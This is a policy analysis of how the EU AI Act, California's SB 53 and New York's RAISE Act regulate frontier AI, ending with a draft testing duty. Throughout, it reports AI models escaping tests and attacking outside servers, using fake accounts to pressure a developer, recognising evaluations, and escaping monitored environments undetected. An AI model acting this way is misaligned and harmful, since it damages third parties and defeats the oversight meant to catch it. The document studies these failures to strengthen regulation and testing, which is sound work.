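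A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the story, says the Office sent the two companies further requests because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

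At least one company also seems to have failed to meet the reporting duty. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Code's incident deadlines are among its most precise rules, but the AI Office can enforce them only if it learns that an incident happened.

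These cases raise the legal question of whether the Commission's powers cover a model that is still in testing, which the Code can't settle. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market.

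The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which favours the Commission. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a company can't recall a model it has never released. The Commission's case is therefore stronger for a model a company is preparing to sell than for one it intends to keep for its own use.

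The Code also applies during development, but it requires the full risk assessment only before release and after certain material changes or incidents. Until then, a company may use lighter evaluations at times it chooses. A model could therefore attack someone else's servers during a test before its developer has completed the assessment meant to prevent such harm. An earlier full assessment, for example before a company gives a highly capable model tools that could reach the internet, would address this risk more directly than a recall.

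Critics want more than information requests. In Soares's article, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says these are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law for Parliament, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

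## California and New York: duties filled in by the companies' own frameworks

California's law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but doesn't specify which safeguards a developer must have. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. New York has copied most of this law and added a state office with some power to make rules.

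In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis, calls the bill that followed, SB 53, "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The committee also describes amendments that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (Goodwin, 2025).

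### What a framework must cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 600 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would just exceed California's threshold. Only "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must write a framework.

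The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The list doesn't include large-scale manipulation, one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks.

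The company must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
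- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models against theft;
- identifying and responding to serious incidents;
- making sure its staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including that a model gets around oversight.

The law doesn't specify what approach a company must take to any of these subjects. For example, a company has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but no provision sets a minimum number of assessors or specifies what they must see. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. The subjects are the same in both states, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical, though their wording differs slightly.

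Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and Anthropic chose the tiers and the safeguards for each. Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it. California can penalise Anthropic for not following the framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the policy, the state would probably have to show that the company had made a misleading statement.

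### Breaches, and what California may redefine

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, whereas the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish short transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

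By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the legislature would have to make any change. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk or what frameworks must contain. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. The only regulations SB 53 expressly allows it to adopt would let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting scheme instead. In EU terms, SB 53 is a Level 1 law with almost no Level 2 rules, and the companies write the detail themselves.

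### New York's office

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely and leaves the companies, rather than the state, to fill in the specifics. New York's negotiators also dropped a duty to have outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

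The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It assigns oversight to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

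The office may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks, or more information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, and it is broader than anything in SB 53. But the law's examples all concern information, and no provision clearly lets the office set a capability threshold, prescribe a test or stop a release. If the office required companies to report the results of a particular test, it might influence how they test without formally ordering them to run it, though a company could challenge the requirement in court.

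The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later. The article mentions no proposed rules, so developers will probably start with only the text of the law.

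### Assessing catastrophic risk before release

The table compares the two states with the EU on this one duty. The EU column applies to companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk threshold | Company | Company | Company, with a written justification |
| Outside evaluators | Company discloses how far it used them | Same as California | Required, with two exceptions |
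| What the company provides at release | Public summary of its assessments | Public summary of its assessments | Full report to the AI Office |
| Who checks | Attorney general | State office and attorney general | AI Office |
| Power to restrict or recall a model | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act | Yes |

Companies set their own thresholds in all three places, so the more important difference is what happens when a company weakens one. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into at least half of a set of simulated networks, and its new model breaks into 60%. Releasing the model without the safeguards would violate the framework and risk a fine. But the company could raise the threshold to 70% on 1 March and release the model without them on 2 March. Under both state laws, it would have until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification.

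The company would face a legal risk if its website still showed the old limit on 2 March, because the state could call that misleading or argue that the published framework remained binding. The company could avoid this risk by publishing the change on the first day. Neither law requires anyone to approve the change or sets a standard for its justification.

In the EU, the AI Office could still find the 70% limit too weak under Article 55, much as British supervisors fined Citigroup because its controls weren't "effective". SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require safeguards to be effective or risks to be acceptable, so a state lawyer would have little basis for judging whether the new limit is strict enough.

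The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that are not yet on the market. Their definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training a model, and frameworks must cover risks from internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. EU lawyers still disagree on whether the AI Act covers such models.

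### California sues OpenAI

This clarity has been less useful in practice than it might seem. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

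The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and of ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations.

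The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets it rely on violations of other statutes, and especially since it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety controls. But the older laws have the advantage that the state can ask the court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for fines.

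SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may also not clearly cover the attack. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, whose legal definition includes a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if its behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A company could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a serious break-in at another company's servers. New York uses the same definition, though its reporting deadline is much shorter.

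### Is it better to let companies write the rules?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues for this approach. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies, which have much of the expertise, disclose their methods and evidence while the state checks their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

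The approach is fast. SB 53 applied, with frameworks in place, three months after Newsom signed it, while the seven financial standards compared earlier took a median of about three years. Companies can revise a framework when testing methods improve, and outsiders can compare the published versions. If several developers use similar tests for the same danger, a later rule could start from those tests.

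Much depends on checking whether companies comply, and this is the weaker part of the approach. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives no agency routine access to the complete test results. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The RAISE Act has no such whistleblower provisions.

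AI companies also assess their own work, as banks with internal models do. Unlike the banks' models, these assessments don't need a supervisor's approval, and catastrophic AI accidents are too rare to expose errors in them.

Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to specific safeguards at a 50% success rate can be shown to have broken that commitment, but this is almost impossible if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards after "careful" review. Criticism from customers, employees or researchers may encourage companies to write more precise frameworks, but doing so increases their legal risk.

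The Carnegie report accepts that California should go further than SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, making sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. New York is already considering a "RAISE Act 2.0", which would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Hochul has also suggested that the state could require a "kill switch". Financial firms have had to build one into their trading systems since 2018, but stopping an AI model is harder to define than cancelling an order, particularly if the model has copied itself elsewhere.

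### The threat from Washington

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since passed its own law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, the National Law Review reports. That order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

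An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in November 2026 New York was still registering developers for the January start. A federal statute would be a much greater threat to both states' laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the US Constitution would have the same effect on the RAISE Act. If Congress overrode the framework duties without replacing them, companies could keep their frameworks but would no longer face a state penalty for ignoring them.

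## A worked specification for testing an advanced AI model

The EU, California and New York all leave AI developers to choose their own tests and risk limits. Suppose the EU wanted to set more of these itself for one danger, a model that breaks into computer systems it has no permission to use, as several models did during tests in 2026. Developers would have to test for this behaviour before releasing a model. The following steps draft such a duty, with illustrative terms and numbers, to find out which methods from financial rulemaking still work when the system under test is an AI model.

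### Principles or rules?

Legislators could write the duty as a principle, such as "models should be safe and secure", or as a rule that prescribes a particular test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Rules give companies more certainty and usually cost less to enforce, but they go out of date, and companies may obey the wording while defeating the purpose. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and ran cleaner during it. Principles last longer and can work even when nobody yet knows the best method, but it is harder to prove that a company has broken one.

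For advanced AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice depends on seven stated assumptions, the most debatable being that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The history of bank models suggests that this is true but that assessment can take years, since inspectors found many faults before the standard was ready but needed years on site.

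The right level of detail can also differ between parts of the same duty, so legislators can choose separately for each part.

| Part of the duty | Illustrative content | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The developer shows that the model is very unlikely to break into systems, in conditions close to real use | Law |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials, with 95% confidence | Delegated act |
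| Method | How to design trials, count failures and allow for similar trials | Harmonised standard |
| Current tasks | A list that the AI Office can replace quickly | Guidance |
| Tester | Right of access and right to report to the AI Office | Law, with qualifications in a delegated act |
| Evidence | A record of every trial, including abandoned ones | Implementing act |
| Revision | A fixed date for each review | Law |

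The threshold is a political choice, so it belongs in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can veto. The legislators would first have to give the Commission the power to adopt one. They should also put "conditions close to real use" in the law itself, because the dispute over vacuum cleaners showed that a test's conditions can be an essential element, which the Commission may not change.

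Methods change faster, which favours a voluntary standard, since a developer with a better test could then use it.

### What the model has to do

In one trial, the model might have to update a simulated company's customer records. Its instructions forbid it to use a neighbouring server, but that server offers a shortcut and has a weak password. The model fails the trial if it tries to log in to that server. Testers should also run some trials in which they tell the model to break in. If it can't, a good result in the main test may show only that the model lacks the skill.

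Trading firms must prove that their systems can handle twice their recent peak load. Testers of an AI model can likewise double anything they can measure. If the developer expects customers to run ten copies of the model for eight hours, the test could use twenty copies for sixteen hours, and an inspector could confirm both figures from the logs. Temptation has no unit, so nobody can require a task that tempts the model twice as much, and someone has to judge how difficult or tempting the tasks should be. Doubling the hours may not double the risk either, because a model may look for forbidden routes only after the permitted ones have failed.

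Testers are also running out of difficult tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for an earlier model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all agreed, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed.

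When a trading firm must test its systems at double its load, the test adjusts as the firm's activity changes. A fixed list of AI tasks may be useless for the next model, so the draft leaves the list to guidance and puts only the method for designing tasks in the standard.

### How many trials?

If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The draft allows a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at most a 5% chance of passing:

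0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it wants to allow one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4,750 trials. The longer test is worth considering because good models often fail the shorter one. The last column of the table shows how often a model ten times better than the threshold would pass.

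| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |

The developer must choose a row before it starts. If it could run 3,000 trials and extend the test to 4,750 after seeing one failure, a model exactly at the threshold would have almost an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. If it could repeat the 3,000-trial test ten times and submit the best result, the chance would be 40%. The draft therefore requires a record of every trial, including those in abandoned tests.

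At an assumed €20 per trial for computing and checking, 3,000 trials cost €60,000, which is little for a company that trains such models. But the threshold is not very strict. If customers gave the model a million similar jobs a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 attempted break-ins a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take 3 million clean trials and cost €60 million. For very severe harms, a developer can't realistically prove safety by counting trials alone.

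### When trials are not independent

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. A developer might instead write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as 30 trials, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

The repetitions will usually be similar but not identical. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the trials within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 275 independent ones. The developer could then rule out only rates above 1.1%, which is eleven times the threshold.

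Real failures also cluster. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found four incidents, or one in 120 million transcripts, but all four occurred in security tests built by the same partner, which had told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic had already found three of them in a narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. A model that failed at that rate would complete 3,000 trials without a failure 94% of the time.

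The standard should therefore set minimum numbers of both trials and different scenarios, and require scenarios from several designers. In this case, a thousand more trials from other designers might never have revealed the fault in one partner's setup.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model can start treating situations as possible tests without anyone intending it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 identified its situation as a possible evaluation of whether it behaves as intended.

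If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of the 3,000 trials, only the other 120 trials provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. Its suspicion doesn't prove that it would otherwise have behaved worse.

| 3,000 trials without a failure | Failure rates that the result rules out |
|---|---|
| All independent | above 0.1% |
| 30 scenarios, fairly similar repetitions (ρ = 0.1) | above 1.1% |
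| Independent, but the model suspects a test in 96% | above 2.5% |
| 30 scenarios, identical repetitions | above 9.5% |

The developer would need to run 75,000 trials, at a cost of €1.5 million, to get 3,000 in which the model was not suspicious. Even then, testers would have to be able to identify those 3,000. They can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly reason without writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

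Experts can examine the same incident and still disagree about whether a model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

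In attack tests on banks, testers deal with a related problem by keeping the test secret from the defenders. AI testers would have to keep it secret from the model. They could build trials from real past jobs, but they can't be sure this would hide the test. The draft should therefore require developers to report results separately for trials with and without signs that the model suspected a test, and to keep looking for failures after release. Until testers can reliably detect when a model knows it is being tested, a developer shouldn't claim that the 95% confidence applies to real use.

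### Who runs the test?

The specification could borrow two requirements from the rules for attack tests on banks. First, the developer would propose the scope of the test and justify any exclusions, such as a tool that customers will be able to connect to the model, and the AI Office would have to approve the scope. Second, testers would need relevant experience and no financial stake in the result.

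Access to the model and control over the results are harder to arrange. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment and published a summary in September 2026 (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access for its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

The following month, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the report's public version made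 them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. The company made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a legal duty shouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

The review also suggests requiring a developer to state, as part of the evidence, whether its model passed because it could not break in, it chose not to, or a safeguard stopped it. If the model could not break in, the result may not hold for its successor.

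Developers have since given outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, including METR, and describes procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic also gave METR extensive access to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

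Anthropic's reason for secrecy is legitimate, but readers can't judge such a disagreement without the evidence. Under the draft, the tester would send the full report to the AI Office, which already handles confidential documents, and the Office would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that access is enough. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is the most important, and legislation could address it by giving testers the right to enter and to report. Legislation can't so easily provide enough qualified people without close ties to AI companies.

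A realistic test can also harm outsiders. AISI had given models internet access because real attackers would have it, and some models used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest security tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. These precautions are necessary but may make a test easier for a model to recognise. Banks' testers can work on live systems because they understand which actions are forbidden and can be held responsible for them. For a model that has not yet passed the test, the draft should require isolation and accept some loss of realism.

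### A common benchmark and a floor

Supervisors compare banks by giving them the same portfolio to assess. The AI Office could similarly give every developer the same secret tasks, but it would have few results to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, whereas the Basel Committee's exercise on loans covered 32 banks.

The Office could use the idea more effectively to compare how developers count failures. It would send each developer the same 200 transcripts and ask which ones show an attempted break-in. If one developer counts 8 and another counts 20, the difference can't come from their models, because both read the same transcripts. The Office could then clarify the definition before anyone relies on the reported rates.

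The output floor limits how much a bank gains from underestimating its risk. AI has no standard formula that could supply a second estimate, so a floor would have to consist of safeguards that apply whatever the test shows. OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives two examples. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The draft could require isolation during training and testing, and a stop within 60 seconds, which an inspector could time.

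Some developers would have to pay for safeguards that a harmless model doesn't need, and the stop function would be of little use once a model had copied itself elsewhere. But these safeguards work even if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, so the floor is probably the most valuable thing to take from bank regulation.

### Relief for a good record

A payment provider can skip a security check while its fraud rate is low. By analogy, a developer with few confirmed break-ins could run a shorter test for its next model.

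This works much less well for AI, because a developer may find a break-in only by searching for it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. Automated monitoring can also miss incidents. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated environments while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and its normal safeguards were off. Even so, a developer that counted only alarms could have a good record because its monitor missed escapes.

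The record also comes from an older model, which may differ greatly from the one awaiting release. The draft therefore includes no relief, but requires developers to count incidents and blocked attempts in a common format. Without such data, nobody will be able to judge later whether rewarding low rates could work.

### Would a safety case be better?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they are common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case concerns one system, whereas the frameworks that California and New York require describe a company's general policy. Developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a model, and regulators could use them to check compliance.

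This suits a law based on principles, because each developer can choose the evidence that fits its model. It also gives critics specific claims to dispute. In its August report, Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

In a safety case for the draft duty, the 3,000 trials would support only the claim that the model rarely tries to break in. The developer might add that the model's environment would contain most attempts and that monitors would catch the rest. Suppose each of these three protections fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If a single cause defeats them all, they fail together once in 10. The model's ability to recognise tests might be such a cause, because the model could behave well in the trials and also make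 the monitors look better than they are. A safety case has the same problem with independence as repeated trials, but the problem is harder to see in a long written argument.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company wants structured safety documents to be compulsory before anyone continues training the most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, use by its own staff and public release, and it now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

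As these stages show, the draft is wrong to begin the duty at release. That would have been too late for the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also finds that, for misalignment, regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The draft should therefore apply before a developer's staff first use a model widely, and again before release. The floor has to apply earlier, during training.

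But a safety case shouldn't replace the test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It could agree with the conclusion only because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. An official who has to decide before release won't have that later evidence. It is therefore better to require a safety case that includes a minimum test and a floor, so that the official at least has something to check while experts argue about the rest.

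### Three ways to keep the duty working

Financial standards often arrived late, went unrevised or depended on industry expertise. Three additions to the draft, also illustrations, would address these problems.

The law could set review dates. The AI Office would replace at least a third of the tasks every six months, and the Commission would decide every year whether to change the threshold. The Commission would have to publish its reasons even if it changed nothing, because a duty to review alone did not produce new fraud rates for payments. This work might occupy five full-time staff, which is a lot for the AI Office's small team. The most serious argument against these reviews is that companies could lobby for a weaker threshold every year, and Parliament's veto would offer only limited protection against that.

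The law could include a default method for developers to follow if no standard is ready when the duty begins. This method, set out in a one-page annex, would require 3,000 clean trials spread over at least 300 scenarios, an outside tester and a complete record. Developers could use the latest official draft of the standard instead. A developer might have to repeat the test when the final standard arrived, which would cost €60,000 plus the tester's fees. The greater danger is that a crude default becomes permanent, because companies that find it easy to pass would benefit from delaying a better standard. Legislators could reduce that incentive by making the default slightly stricter than the standard is likely to be.

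The third addition is a publicly run team of drafters who don't work for developers. In the UK, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards but would not be compulsory. An EU team of 15 specialists at €300,000 each, including overheads, would cost €4.5 million a year. If computing added another €5 million, a levy on ten developers would come to €950,000 each.

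Money would not guarantee independence. The people who can write such tests have often worked with the developers or could earn much more by joining them. A two-year ban on moving to a developer would help, but it would also discourage some of the best candidates from applying. The team would also need access to unreleased models, because otherwise it would be writing tests for older ones.
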